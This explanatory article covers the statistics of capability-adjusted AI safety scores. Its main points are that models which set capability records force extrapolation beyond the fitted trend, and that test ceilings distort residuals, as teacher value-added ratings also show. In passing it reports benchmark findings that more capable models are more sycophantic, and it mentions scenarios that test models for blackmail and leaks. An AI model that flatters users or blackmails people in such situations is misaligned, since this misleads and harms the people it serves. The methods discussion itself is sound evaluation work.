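# Judging the safety of the newest AI models relative to their capability, when no earlier model was as capable

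## What a capability-adjusted safety score is, and why the newest model falls outside the data

A capability-adjusted safety score compares how safely an AI model behaves with how safely a model of its ability would be expected to behave. It uses a safety benchmark, which is a fixed set of tests of safe behaviour, such as how rarely a model repeats common falsehoods or how often it resists tricks meant to make it misbehave. (Some benchmarks count failures instead, but here a higher score always means a safer model.) It also uses a capability index, a single number that summarises a model's results on many tests of general ability, such as mathematics, programming and factual knowledge. An analyst estimates how safety has tended to vary with capability across a group of existing models. Each model's adjusted score is its actual safety score minus the score expected from that trend.

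When a new model is more capable than all earlier ones, none of them can show what a normal safety score would be at its level of capability. Evaluators have to extrapolate the expected score from the trend among earlier models. These new models are also the ones whose safety people most want to know about.

### Why anyone adjusts for capability

Suppose a company announces that its new model scores 10 points higher than the old one on a test of truthfulness. Part of the gain may come from work on honesty and part from the model's greater factual knowledge, since a model can hardly give a correct answer it hasn't learned. The raw score doesn't separate the two, so a company could present the results of a larger training run as progress on safety.

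*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for that kind of misrepresentation and set out to measure how many safety benchmarks lend themselves to it. The researchers collected results on 12 tests of ability for 27 base models, which have only learned to continue text, and 26 chat models, which have been further trained to follow instructions. The tests included MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems. They rescaled every test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that tests with more spread-out scores would not count for more. Then they computed the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the 12 results that varies most across the models. A model's value on that component is its capability score. Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat, a very small model, scored −7.56, Llama-2 7B Chat scored −1.86 and Llama-3 70B Instruct scored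 4.58.

The component reduces the 12 tests to one number while capturing 78.3% of the variance among the base models and 70.8% among the chat models. It also tracks the amount of computation used in training, with a correlation of 96% for the base models, according to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), the team's own summary of the work.

In the last step, Ren and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark. This measure compares only the order of the models. It is 100% when the safety and capability rankings match, around zero when they are unrelated, and −100% when one is the reverse of the other. For chat models, the correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn conversations graded by a language model, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote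 between the answers of two anonymous models. Both were common measures of "alignment", in the sense of fitting what people want. The team counted anything below 40% as low, and noted that ordinary ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Comparing MT-Bench with that average makes it look a little too much like an ability test, because a single test usually correlates better with a composite than with another single test. Even so, a benchmark that ranks models almost as an ability test would is a poor measure of safety as a separate property.

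Around half of the benchmarks had a high correlation with capability, adamk and colleagues report, including tests of truthfulness and of resistance to a fixed list of adversarial inputs. Tests of bias had relatively low correlations. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and on WMDP, which tests for knowledge useful in making weapons and on which a safer model is one that knows less. Adjusting for capability can therefore raise or lower the safety score expected of a strong model, depending on the benchmark.

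All of these results are correlations. Ren and colleagues did not rate any single model by its distance from a trend, which would require knowing the trend's slope and shape. A rank correlation gives neither. The Spearman correlation is 100% whether safety rises by the same amount with every step in capability or rises steeply at first and then by only hundredths of a point, because the order of the models is the same in both cases. A commenter on the summary by adamk and colleagues asked about this after noticing that a slope appears in one of the paper's diagrams but is never defined in the methods section. adamk replied that the team had mainly worked with correlations to have a standard measure across benchmarks.

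Another commenter pointed out that more capable models also tend to be newer, and that developers may have put more safety work into newer models. The correlation could then reflect industry habits over a few years more than anything about the benchmark. adamk agreed that the correlations do not establish causation, and added that the team does not claim they will persist for more capable models or for models with new safety techniques. Anyone who rates a record-setting model by its distance from the old trend has to assume that they will.

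### The regression and the residual

The usual way to turn a trend into an expected score is linear regression. The analyst plots each model as a point, with capability along the bottom and safety up the side, and draws the straight line

predicted safety = a + b × capability

with a and b chosen so that the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line add up to as little as possible. The gap for one model is its residual:

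residual = actual safety − predicted safety

The residual is the capability-adjusted safety score. A positive score means the model is safer than expected for its capability, and a negative score means it is less safe.

An invented data set will make this easier to follow. It contains 21 models, one at each whole number of capability from 130 to 150, and the fitted line is

safety = 70 + 1.25 × (capability − 140)

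A model of average capability, 140, has an expected safety score of 70, and each additional point of capability raises the expected score by 1.25. The expected score is 57.5 at the bottom of the capability range and 82.5 at the top. The residual standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between a model's actual and expected scores, is 6 points.

Suppose one model has a capability of 145 and a safety score of 80, and another has a capability of 135 and a safety score of 72. The line predicts safety scores of 76.25 for the first and 63.75 for the second, so their residuals are +3.75 and +8.25. The more capable model is 8 points safer on the raw score, but the other has the better adjusted score. A hospital choosing between them should compare the raw scores, because the model's actual behaviour will affect patients. Someone who wants to know which developer achieved more safety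 than capability alone would have produced has a reason to compare the residuals.

In this kind of regression, the residuals of the fitted models always average zero, however safe the models are overall. If all 21 models became 30 points less safe, the line would drop by 30 points and each residual would stay the same. A residual of zero means that a model is as safe as is typical for its capability among these models, which may not be safe enough.

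Schools and investors use residuals in much the same way. Schools use value-added models to rate teachers by how far their pupils' test scores are above or below what a regression predicts from the pupils' earlier scores. This is meant to avoid crediting teachers merely for having been given a strong class.

The corresponding figure for an investment fund is alpha, which is the fund's return minus the return expected from its exposure to known market risks. If a fund rose 20% in a year when that exposure alone would have returned 20%, its alpha is zero.

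### Why a record-setting model has no support

The support of a regression is the range of capability among the models used to fit it. In the invented data, it runs from 130 to 150. A prediction at 145 can be checked against the models at 144, 145 and 146, which would reveal a large error in the line. Using the line outside the support is extrapolation, and the data contain no models there to check the prediction against.

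Suppose a new model has a capability of 167 and a safety score of 92. The formula gives an expected score of 70 + 1.25 × 27 = 103.75, so the residual is 92 − 103.75 = −11.75, almost two residual standard deviations below the line. The new model therefore looks unsafe for its capability, even though its score is 9.5 points above the line's highest value within the range of the data. (If the test has a maximum of 100, no model could reach the expected score.) But this result assumes that safety keeps rising by 1.25 points per point of capability from 150 to 167. If the relation levelled off at 150, the expected score would be 82.5 and the same model would have a residual of +9.5. The data from the 21 models can't show which is right. The line itself also has some error, which grows with distance from the data.

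Any model that sets a capability record falls outside the support, because the support ends at the highest capability among the earlier models. A larger collection of earlier models makes the line steadier between 130 and 150 but doesn't move that upper edge. Adding the new model to the data and refitting the line doesn't help much either. The support then nominally extends to 167, but there are no models between 150 and 167, and the new model influences the line used to judge it.

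### How often models set records

How much this matters depends on how often new models set capability records and by how much. The best running series is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. A single benchmark is no use for a long series because models soon score near the maximum. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. By August 2025, GPT-5 at its medium setting scored 87% on the competition problems and 25% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test. The ECI uses models tested on more than one benchmark to put such tests on a single scale.

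The formula that Epoch AI fits for this purpose is

performance(m, b) = σ(α<sub>b</sub> × [C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>])

Here C<sub>m</sub> is the capability of model m, D<sub>b</sub> is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α<sub>b</sub> is a slope that sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs from 0 to 1. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. When capability is far above difficulty, the curve flattens near 100%. The fitting procedure estimates the difficulties and capabilities together, and one earlier edition used 1,123 results covering 147 models and 39 benchmarks.

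The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI scaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and there is no maximum. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Because Epoch fits all the scores jointly, a model's score can change when Epoch adds results for other models. For example, o3 scored about 144 in one edition and 147 in a later one. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, introduced a new version of the method with better-founded uncertainty ranges, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

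The record at the end of November 2026 is 174. Claude Fable 5.2 set it on its release on 9 November, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Astra had taken the lead in September with a score then put at 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The table compares these two records with three earlier ones from Epoch AI's series. The last column shows how far each model fell outside the range of the data in a regression on every earlier model on the index.

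| Model | Release | ECI | Points above the previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 (as first scored) | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 5 |

Records like these are frequent. GPT-4 led for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times by mid-2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks (The Decoder, *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, based on Epoch's data). Anyone publishing adjusted scores on release day during that period would have had to extrapolate for each new leader.

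The case is slightly different when the newest model ties with an earlier one. Later in November the newsletter writer thezvi noted, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that Epoch rated GPT-6.2 Astra as equally capable as the earlier Fable 5.2. Astra 6.2 is then strictly within the range of the data, but one model is weak evidence of what is typical at that level.

A step of two to six points is a modest extrapolation, but it assumes that every model on the capability index has also been given the safety test. When some have not, a gap as large as the invented model's 17 points is plausible. If the safety data end with GPT-5, at 150, and the next model tested is GPT-6 Astra, the gap is 16 to 19 points, depending on the edition of the index. Epoch AI estimates that the top of the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so safety data that have not been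 updated for about 15 months will leave a similar gap. The gap is much larger for older studies. Llama-3 70B Instruct, one of the stronger chat models in the work of Ren and colleagues, scored about 122 in an earlier edition of the index, some 50 points below the present record.

A model moves inside the data as developers release more capable ones. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page, GPT-5.2 ranked 2nd of 151 models at its release in December 2025, which made it a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its day. When Epoch's list had grown to 242 models, GPT-5.2 ranked 44th, with a score of 155, and the best model scored 173. Calculating an adjusted score for GPT-5.2 no longer requires extrapolation, if enough of the more capable models have taken the same safety test.

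## What happens to the fitted line beyond the last data point

The residual of a record-setting model has three parts:

residual = own deviation + curve error + noise

The model's own deviation is how much safer it really is than the average model of its capability, which is what readers of an adjusted score want to know. The curve error is the true average at that capability minus the fitted line's value there. The noise is the model's score on this run of the test minus the score it would average over many runs.

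The identity comes from writing a model's actual score as f(x) + own deviation + noise, where f(x) is the true average safety at capability x. Subtracting the line's value at x leaves the model's own deviation, the noise, and the curve error, which is the difference between f(x) and the line.

The invented model with a capability of 167 and a safety score of 92 has a residual of −11.75, which could have several explanations. The line may be right, and the model 11.75 points less safe than is typical at that capability. The true average at 167 may instead be 92, which would make the model typical. Or the model may be 5 points safer than is typical, with the true average 15 points below the line and noise lowering its score by 1.75. One observation isn't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

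Within the range of the data, neighbouring models would reveal a large error in the fitted line, so a model's residual (the gap between its score and the line) is mostly its own deviation from the trend, plus noise. Repeating the test reduces the noise, but evaluators don't always do it. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared four safety benchmarks for agents (models that act by using software tools) on up to 22 models. They ran each model once per benchmark and note that their uncertainty estimates leave out variation between runs. At 167, beyond the last data point, repeated runs would still reduce the noise but not the error in the line, because every run is compared with the same point on it.

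It isn't obvious that a "true average" exists at a capability no model has reached. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, point out that the usual definition of an average outcome at x applies only where x occurs in the population. They therefore assume a rule that assigns a distribution of outcomes to every x, observed or not. For AI models, that would be the spread of safety scores among the models that developers might build at 167. The average at 167 then exists, but the data don't determine it. Ordinary assumptions such as smoothness are enough to estimate the average at values of x that occur in the population. At other values, Pfister and Bühlmann write, estimation is impossible without an additional assumption about how the relation continues. Linear regression already assumes that the relation stays linear, so the analyst may never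 notice making that assumption.

### What a prediction interval includes

Statistics textbooks do have a formula for the uncertainty of a prediction away from the centre of the data. The standard error of a prediction at capability x is

s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − mean)² / Sxx)

where s is the residual standard deviation, n is the number of models and Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of their capabilities from the mean. The 1 under the root is for the scatter of individual models around the line, the 1/n is for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term is for uncertainty about its slope. An error in the slope does little harm near the centre and more harm further out, so this term grows with distance.

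In the invented data, s is 6, n is 21 and the mean is 140. Sxx is twice the sum of the squares of the whole numbers from 1 to 10, or 770. The range within 2.09 standard errors of the fitted line should contain the scores of 95% of new models, where 2.09 is the usual factor for a sample of this size.

| Capability | Expected score | Standard error | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 70 | 6.1 | 57 to 83 (±13) |
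| 150 | 82.5 | 6.5 | 69 to 96 (±14) |
| 167 | 103.75 | 8.5 | 86 to 121 (±18) |

The new model's score of 92 is inside the interval at 167. The right standard error to use that far beyond the data is 8.5, which puts the model only 1.4 standard errors below the line. So even someone who fully trusts the line has no good grounds for calling the model unusually unsafe.

The interval widens only from ±13 to ±18 for a prediction 17 points past the last model, because the formula accounts for errors in the height and slope of a straight line but not for the possibility that the relation isn't straight. If safety levels off at a capability of 150, a typical model at 167 scores 82.5 and falls below the 95% interval. More data over the same range would make this worse, because with 210 models the interval would shrink to about ±12 and stay centred on 103.75.

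The formula also treats the models as independent draws, but models from the same developer tend to resemble one another. In a larger panel of 41 models, Wang and colleagues adjusted safety for capability and measured how strongly the remaining differences were associated with the developer. The effect size, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.34 for avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and 0.57 for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals. Twenty-one models from a handful of companies therefore provide less information than 21 unrelated models, and the true interval is wider than the formula gives, even at 140.

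### Four curves through the same models

The shape of the relation matters far more than any of this. Three alternatives to the straight line are enough to show it. Two are logistic curves, one flattening below a maximum of 100 and the other below 90. (A ceiling of 100 is natural for a test scored in per cent, and some tests have a lower one in practice.) They have the form

safety = maximum / (1 + e<sup>−(a + k × (capability − 140))</sup>)

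To choose a and k, an analyst can convert the line's values between 130 and 150 to log-odds, a scale on which a logistic curve becomes straight, and fit a line there. This gives a = 0.875 and k = 0.0614 for the maximum of 100, and a = 1.330 and k = 0.0871 for the maximum of 90. The remaining alternative is a quadratic curve with a slight downward bend:

safety = 71.1 + 1.25 × (capability − 140) − 0.03 × (capability − 140)²

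| Curve | Largest distance from the line between 130 and 150 | Expected score at 167 | Residual of a model scoring 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 104 | −12 |
| Logistic, maximum 100 | 1.0 | 93 | −1 |
| Logistic, maximum 90 | 2.4 | 88 | +4 |
| Quadratic, curvature −0.03 | 1.9 | 83 | +9 |

Among the existing models, the alternatives stay within 2.4 points of the line, while individual models typically miss it by about 6. If the scatter has no bend of its own, replacing the line with any alternative raises the sum of squared residuals by less than 4%. At a capability of 167, however, the four expected scores are spread over 21 points. A model there with a score of 92 is much less safe than expected, about as safe as expected or much safer, depending on which of the four fits is used, and the 21 existing models provide almost no basis for choosing.

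A careful analyst would test for a bend before relying on the straight line, but finding no significant curvature in these data would give almost no support for the line at 167. A curvature of 0.03 moves the expected score by 21 points, yet the standard error of the curvature is about 0.04. A conventional significance test would therefore detect a bend of that size in only about one data set in ten. Detecting it four times out of five would take roughly 290 models spread over the same range.

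The analyst could instead fit a quadratic and estimate the curvature from the data. The prediction interval would then include the uncertainty about the curvature, and at 167 it would be about ±61 points, wide enough to cover almost any possible score. The straight line's interval of ±18 comes from the same 21 models and is narrower only because the analyst has fixed the curvature at zero.

Real data sets are often no larger than this one. In samples this small, even the strength of the relation is hard to estimate, so the data won't show whether it bends. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues studied, asks a model to judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Among the first nine models they tested, the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised had a rank correlation of 0.85 with its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. With 20 models,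 the correlation was 0.16.

Agreement among a few fitted curves would not settle the matter either. *Stable but Hidden* (2026) proves that disagreement among a finite set of fitted models is only a lower limit on the disagreement that the data permit. The fitted models can agree perfectly while the real ambiguity is large if they all leave out the same possibility, as ten regressions with different control variables but the same straight-line form might. By the same reasoning, the 21-point spread in the table is a minimum, since other curves that fit the 21 AI models equally well would fall outside it.

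Data from beyond 150 does separate the curves. The straight line and the quadratic are 2 points apart at 150, nearly 6 at 155 and 11 at 160. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) analyses the general case of two functions that nearly coincide inside a window and move apart at some minimum rate past its edge. If their typical gap inside the window is ε and the rate is r, then observations spread over a strip of width √3 × ε/r past the edge distinguish the functions at least as well as the same number of observations inside the window. For the line and the quadratic, that width is less than 3 points of capability. A few models just past the old record would therefore help more in determining the curve's shape than the same number of additional models between 130 and 150.

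### How far is too far

Political scientists ran into this problem when they used regressions to predict what would happen under conditions very different from any on record. In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2006) use the example of a regression in which one more year of education raises annual income by $1,000. The same equation implies that 50 more years would raise it by $50,000, and nothing in the equation shows where the answer stops making sense. A confidence interval widens with distance from the data, but it is still calculated on the assumption that the equation is right. The data can test the assumption of a straight line only within the range they cover. King and Zeng argue that looking for a better-fitting equation doesn't help, because far from the data there is nothing to compare the candidates with.

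They also prove that the scope for disagreement grows with distance. Take two fitted curves that give about the same answer at the centre of the data, and suppose that one never has a slope steeper than L₁ and the other never steeper than L₂. On the way from the centre to a distant point, the first can move by at most L₁ × distance and the second by at most L₂ × distance. At worst they move in opposite directions, so the gap between them is at most

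(L₁ + L₂) × distance

For the straight line and the quadratic in the invented data, the steepest slopes between 130 and 167 are 1.25 and 1.85, and 167 is 27 points from the centre. The formula therefore gives an upper limit of 84 points for the gap, which is actually 21. It shows that two equally good curves may disagree more the further out they go, but not whether they do.

King and Zeng proposed a practical test that doesn't depend on any particular curve, which is to count the observations close to the case in question. With one explanatory variable, their distance between two cases is the difference divided by the range of the data. As a rule of thumb, an observation is close if its distance is below a threshold that they describe as roughly the average distance between all pairs of observations. In the invented data, that average is 7.3 capability points, or 0.37 of the range. A new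 model at 152 then has six close neighbours, the models from 145 to 150. A model at 157 has one, and a model at 158 or above has none. The model at 167 is 0.85 of the range away from its nearest neighbour. These counts give a rough idea of how an adjusted score becomes less reliable beyond the data, though the cut-off is a convention and other choices would be as defensible.

With several explanatory variables, a case can require extrapolation without being extreme on any one of them. The convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the data points, then replaces the range from minimum to maximum. King and Zeng applied this to a data set on the causes of state failure. They asked what would have happened if every full democracy had been an autocracy and every autocracy a full democracy, and found that 71.6% of the 5,814 country-years required extrapolation. Canada as an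 autocracy in 1996 was outside the hull because no autocracy resembled Canada in other respects, while Poland as an autocracy in 1990 was inside. Similarly, if an analyst adjusts for training computation as well as capability, an unusually efficient AI model may lie outside the hull even though its capability is ordinary.

One objection is that this is too cautious when the form of the relation is known. In 2008, Sambanis and Michaelides proposed alternative measures of model dependence that rely on stronger assumptions. King and Zeng acknowledged in their reply, *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009), that their own measures may be too conservative if those assumptions are correct, but added that observational data can't test the assumptions and that researchers are usually unsure of the functional form. The disagreement is about how much anyone knows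 about the curve from sources other than the data being fitted.

Scaling laws, which relate a language model's prediction error to its size and training, are the obvious example of curves with a good forecasting record. But Zhao and Ren (2026) note in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that the forecast band holds only if the assumed power law does, and that changes in the training method or data can change the curve itself. Ren and colleagues measured the relationship between safety and capability with rank correlations, which provide no curve to extend.

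### A measure of uncertainty that comes only from the assumptions

The prediction interval describes what the analyst doesn't know because the sample is small. Another kind of uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data inside the support, and Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, give it a formal definition. Start with a class of functions, such as all straight lines, and take any two members that agree everywhere on the support. The extrapolation uncertainty at distance δ is the largest difference that any such pair can have at a point no more than δ outside the support:

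U(δ) = largest value of |f(x′) − g(x′)|

Here x′ ranges over all points within δ of the support, and f and g range over all pairs in the class that agree on the support.

For straight lines, U(δ) is zero at every distance, because two lines that agree on an interval are the same line. The interval in the invented data is narrow because the linear model has no uncertainty of this kind. For functions whose slope stays between −L and L, U(δ) is 2Lδ, since one function can rise at slope L while another falls at slope −L. If the analyst knows only that the function never decreases, U(δ) is infinite.

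We can calculate expected scores directly from these results. Suppose the true relation between 130 and 150 is exactly the fitted line, which ends at 82.5, and the new model is 17 points beyond the end of the line.

| Assumption beyond 150 | Possible expected scores at 167 | Possible residuals of a model scoring 92 |
|---|---|---|
| The straight line continues | 103.75 | −11.75 |
| The slope stays between −1.25 and 1.25 | 61.25 to 103.75 | −11.75 to +30.75 |
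| The slope stays between 0 and 1.25 | 82.5 to 103.75 | −11.75 to +9.5 |
| Safety never falls as capability rises | 82.5 or more | +9.5 or less |

In the two rows that limit the slope, the straight line gives the highest expected score in the range. If the relation is more likely to flatten than to steepen, the straight line is the choice that makes the new model look worst, although people tend to treat it as neutral. On a benchmark where more capable models do worse, the straight line keeps falling and gives the lowest expected score that the slope limit allows, so the new model looks better than it would against a slower decline.

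In *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply the definition to language models given text unlike anything in their training data. They prove that, for any class of models, the extrapolation uncertainty is zero on the support of the training data and never decreases with distance from it.

The limit on the slope can also come from the data. Pfister and Bühlmann assume that the relation is never steeper or flatter outside the range of the data than it is somewhere inside it, and derive upper and lower bounds from that. In the invented example, the slope of the quadratic curve falls from 1.85 at 130 to 0.65 at 150, where the curve's height is 80.6. If that curve is the true relation, the assumption puts the expected score at 167 between 80.6 + 17 × 0.65 and 80.6 + 17 × 1.85, or from about 92 to 112. But the quadratic itself gives 83,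 because it keeps flattening beyond 150 and then turns down, which the assumption rules out. These bounds show more of the uncertainty than a single line does, but they fail in the case that matters most here, when the relation flattens further after the last data point.

Shen and Meinshausen describe a situation in which data contain information about values beyond their range. If measured capability differs from the capability that actually drives safety, a model listed at 150 may in effect be at 152, and its safety score then carries some information about 152. A method that fits the whole distribution of scores can use this information, whereas ordinary regression fits only the average. Shen and Meinshausen tested their method on air-pollution data, training it only on the lowest quarter of the readings of one pollutant. It predicted well for some distance beyond that quarter before it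 started to drift, while predictions from ordinary regression with the same neural networks scattered as soon as they left the training data. How far such a method can extrapolate depends on the size of the measurement error. An error of two or three index points might help with a model just past the record, but hardly with one 17 points ahead.

### Adding the new model to the regression

An analyst who adds the new model to the data and refits the line lets the model influence its own expected score. Leverage measures how much, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a straight-line fit it is

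leverage = 1/n + (x − mean)² / Sxx

where n, the mean and Sxx now include the new model. In the invented data, n becomes 22, the mean rises to 141.2 and Sxx rises to 1,466. The leverage of the model at 167 is 0.50, against an average of 0.09 for the 22 models. For every point added to the new model's safety score, the line at 167 moves up by half a point.

Refitting the line with the new model included multiplies the model's residual by (1 − leverage). Its residual therefore shrinks from −11.75 to −5.9, although there is no new evidence about its safety. Leverage rises as a model gets further ahead in capability, so this method makes it look more typical. At a capability of 200, the model's leverage would be 0.83, and only about a sixth of its distance from the old line would remain.

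Refitting also changes the other models' scores. The slope drops from 1.25 to 1.04, and the line's value at 150 from 82.5 to about 80.2. The previous leader therefore gains 2.3 points of adjusted safety because a competitor released a model that scored below the old line. For these reasons, the residual of a record-setting model should be calculated from a line fitted without that model, even though the residual then depends entirely on extrapolation.

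Leverage also describes how quickly small errors within the range of the data can grow outside it. Two straight lines with a root-mean-square difference of 1 point across the 21 models can differ by up to 4.6 points at 167. For two equally close quadratics, the difference can reach 22 points. *Optimal Extrapolation Bounds for Sparse Fourier Sums* (2026) derives the corresponding limits for sums of waves and shows that the worst-case error just outside the observed interval can grow exponentially with the number of waves. If the type of curve is unrestricted, a small error inside the interval places no limit on the error outside it. More flexible models fit existing data better, but their flexibility also makes them less useful for predicting the next record.

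### Adjusting by rank

Because the units of a capability index are arbitrary, some researchers replace scores with ranks before adjusting for capability. Wang and colleagues rank the models by capability, by a safety score and by some outside measure, giving tied models the average of their ranks. They regress the safety ranks and the outside ranks separately on the capability ranks, then correlate the two sets of residuals. After adjusting for general knowledge and reasoning, they found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks. Ranks suit this purpose well because no single model with an extreme capability can dominate the result.

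Adjusting by rank doesn't suit a record-setting model. Suppose the invented model joins the other 21 and its 92 is the highest safety score. It then ranks 22nd from the bottom on both capability and safety. When there are no ties, the slope of a regression of safety rank on capability rank equals the Spearman correlation. With a correlation of 0.8, roughly what data like these would produce, the expected safety rank of the most capable model is 11.5 + 0.8 × 10.5 = 19.9. The new model ranks 2.1 places higher, so the adjustment by rank rates it safer than expected, while the straight line puts it 11.75 points below expectation.

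The calculation is the same whether the new model's capability is 151, 167 or 300, because the top model is always one rank above the next. The method therefore treats a 17-point jump like the one-point gaps between the earlier models. If safety normally rises with capability, a developer could release a far more capable model with a safety score barely above the old best, and the adjustment by rank would count it as a success.

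## When the safety test has a ceiling: the lesson of teachers with high-scoring pupils

A safety test scored in per cent cannot go above 100, but a straight line used to predict the score can. In the invented data, the line reaches 100 at a capability of 164. At the new model's capability of 167, the expected score is 103.75. If the model passed every item on the test, its residual would be 100 − 103.75 = −3.75, and a perfect score would count as less safe than expected.

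The ceiling, the highest score a test allows, also matters when the expected score doesn't exceed it. No residual can be larger than the ceiling minus the expected score. In the invented data, the best possible residual is +30 at a capability of 140, +17.5 at 150 and +5 at 160, but a model at 160 could score as much as 95 points below expectation. The most capable models can therefore look much less safe than expected, but only slightly safer.

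### Perfect scores rank models in reverse order of capability

Suppose several models reach the ceiling, M. Each of them has

residual = M − a − b × capability

M, a and b are the same for every model with a perfect score, so only capability affects the order of these models. If one is d points more capable than another, its residual is b × d lower. When safety rises with capability, b is positive and the residuals rank these models in reverse order of capability. On a test where more capable models do worse, b is negative and the most capable of them comes first. If a developer raised a model's capability from 150 to 160 and it kept its perfect score, its adjusted score would fall from +17.5 to +5.

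This ranking has some merit. If capability by itself makes models safer, a weak model's perfect score is probably due more to its developer's safety work than a strong model's is, and the adjustment is meant to reward that work. But the stronger model might pass harder items that the weaker one fails, and the residual from the easier test would still rank it second.

Replacing the line with a curve that stays below 100 solves only part of the problem. The table uses the logistic curve fitted earlier to the same data, with a maximum of 100.

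| Capability of a model scoring 100 | Expected score, straight line | Residual | Expected score, logistic curve | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 82.5 | +17.5 | 81.6 | +18.4 |
| 160 | 95 | +5 | 89.1 | +10.9 |
| 167 | 103.75 | −3.75 | 92.6 | +7.4 |
| 180 | 120 | −20 | 96.5 | +3.5 |

The logistic curve always gives a perfect score a positive residual, but it still reverses the order, as any curve that keeps rising would.

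### A class predicted to reach the 97th percentile

Schools had the same problem when they began to rate teachers with value-added models, because some teachers' pupils start the year near the top of the test. Marder (2012), in *Measuring Teacher Quality with Value-added Modeling*, points out that if a whole class begins with perfect scores, the best its teacher can hope for is that nobody's score falls. A value-added model is supposed to allow for this by predicting that such pupils will stay near the top instead of improving. That prediction is more reasonable, but it still leaves pupils almost no room to exceed it.

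Carolyn Abbott taught mathematics at the Anderson School, a public school in Manhattan for gifted pupils. New York City rated its teachers in a Teacher Data Report, which predicted pupils' scores on the state tests from their scores the year before. *Gross miscalculation* (2012), Join the Future's digest of an article by the sociologist Aaron Pallas, reports that Abbott's seventh-grade pupils scored at the 98th percentile of the city in 2009. The city's model predicted that they would reach the 97th percentile as eighth-graders, but they reached the 89th, which put Abbott near the bottom of 1,300 eighth-grade mathematics teachers. According to eSchool News' *Meet the ‘worst’ 8th grade math teacher in NYC*, her report rated her above 32% of teachers for seventh grade and 0% for eighth grade.

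Pupils predicted to rank at the 97th percentile can beat the prediction by at most about two percentile points but can fall short of it by more than 90. Abbott had also taught these pupils in seventh grade, so her success that year raised the standard for her rating the next year.

The ceiling can't be the whole explanation, though, because the class finished well below it. Anderson taught the material on the eighth-grade test in fifth or sixth grade, and Abbott's eighth-graders were learning high-school algebra. Duffy (2012), in *‘Worst’ Math Teacher in NYC Questions Ranking*, adds that the test mattered little to these pupils, who already knew which high school they would attend. In January, every pupil who took the Regents exam in algebra, a more advanced state test, passed, and more than a third scored 100. These results show that the pupils had learned mathematics that the test behind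 Abbott's rating didn't cover, though they don't prove that she was an excellent teacher, since gifted pupils might have passed under anyone.

### The Lederman case

Sheri Lederman, a fourth-grade teacher in Great Neck, New York, challenged a similar rating in court. The state gave her a growth score of 14 out of 20 for 2012–13, which it classed as "Effective", and a 1 for 2013–14, which it classed as "Ineffective". Her pupils' results had changed little between the two years. In 2012–13, 68.75% of them met the state standard in each subject, English and mathematics. In 2013–14, 61.1% met it in English and 72.2% in mathematics, against a state average of 31%.

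Her lawyers gave the example of a pupil who had scored 394 in third-grade mathematics, at the 100th percentile. The state's model predicted 399 for fourth grade, but the pupil scored 377, with 64 questions right and two wrong. Lederman's growth score for that pupil was 27 out of 100. Only the two missed questions could have made up the 22-point shortfall. Whether a pupil near the top of such a scale appears to have progressed can depend on one careless mistake.

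The state replied that Lederman was confusing achievement with growth. Her pupils scored well, but they had made less progress than other pupils with similar earlier scores. Daniel Sherman, an economist at the company that built the growth model, said that 26 of her 32 pupils had done less well than similar pupils elsewhere. (The percentages above are what a class of 18 would produce, with 11 and 13 pupils meeting the standards, so the 32 may include the same children's results in two subjects.)

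Sherman also looked up the 100 teachers in the state whose pupils had the most similar average earlier scores. The table compares their ratings with the statewide shares. Pallas, an expert witness for Lederman, said the state fixed those shares in advance.

| Rating | All teachers | The 100 teachers with the most similar pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Highly effective | 7% | 5 |
| Effective | 77% | 80 |
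| Developing | 9% | 12 |
| Ineffective | 7% | 3 |

This is the state's best evidence. The lowest two categories held 16% of teachers statewide, so if the model had been heavily biased against teachers with such pupils, many more than 15 of the 100 should have been in them. But a model can be fair to a group on average and still give unreliable scores to individual small classes. Lederman's rating fell by two categories in one year and returned to "Effective" in the next, which is hard to explain by changes in her teaching.

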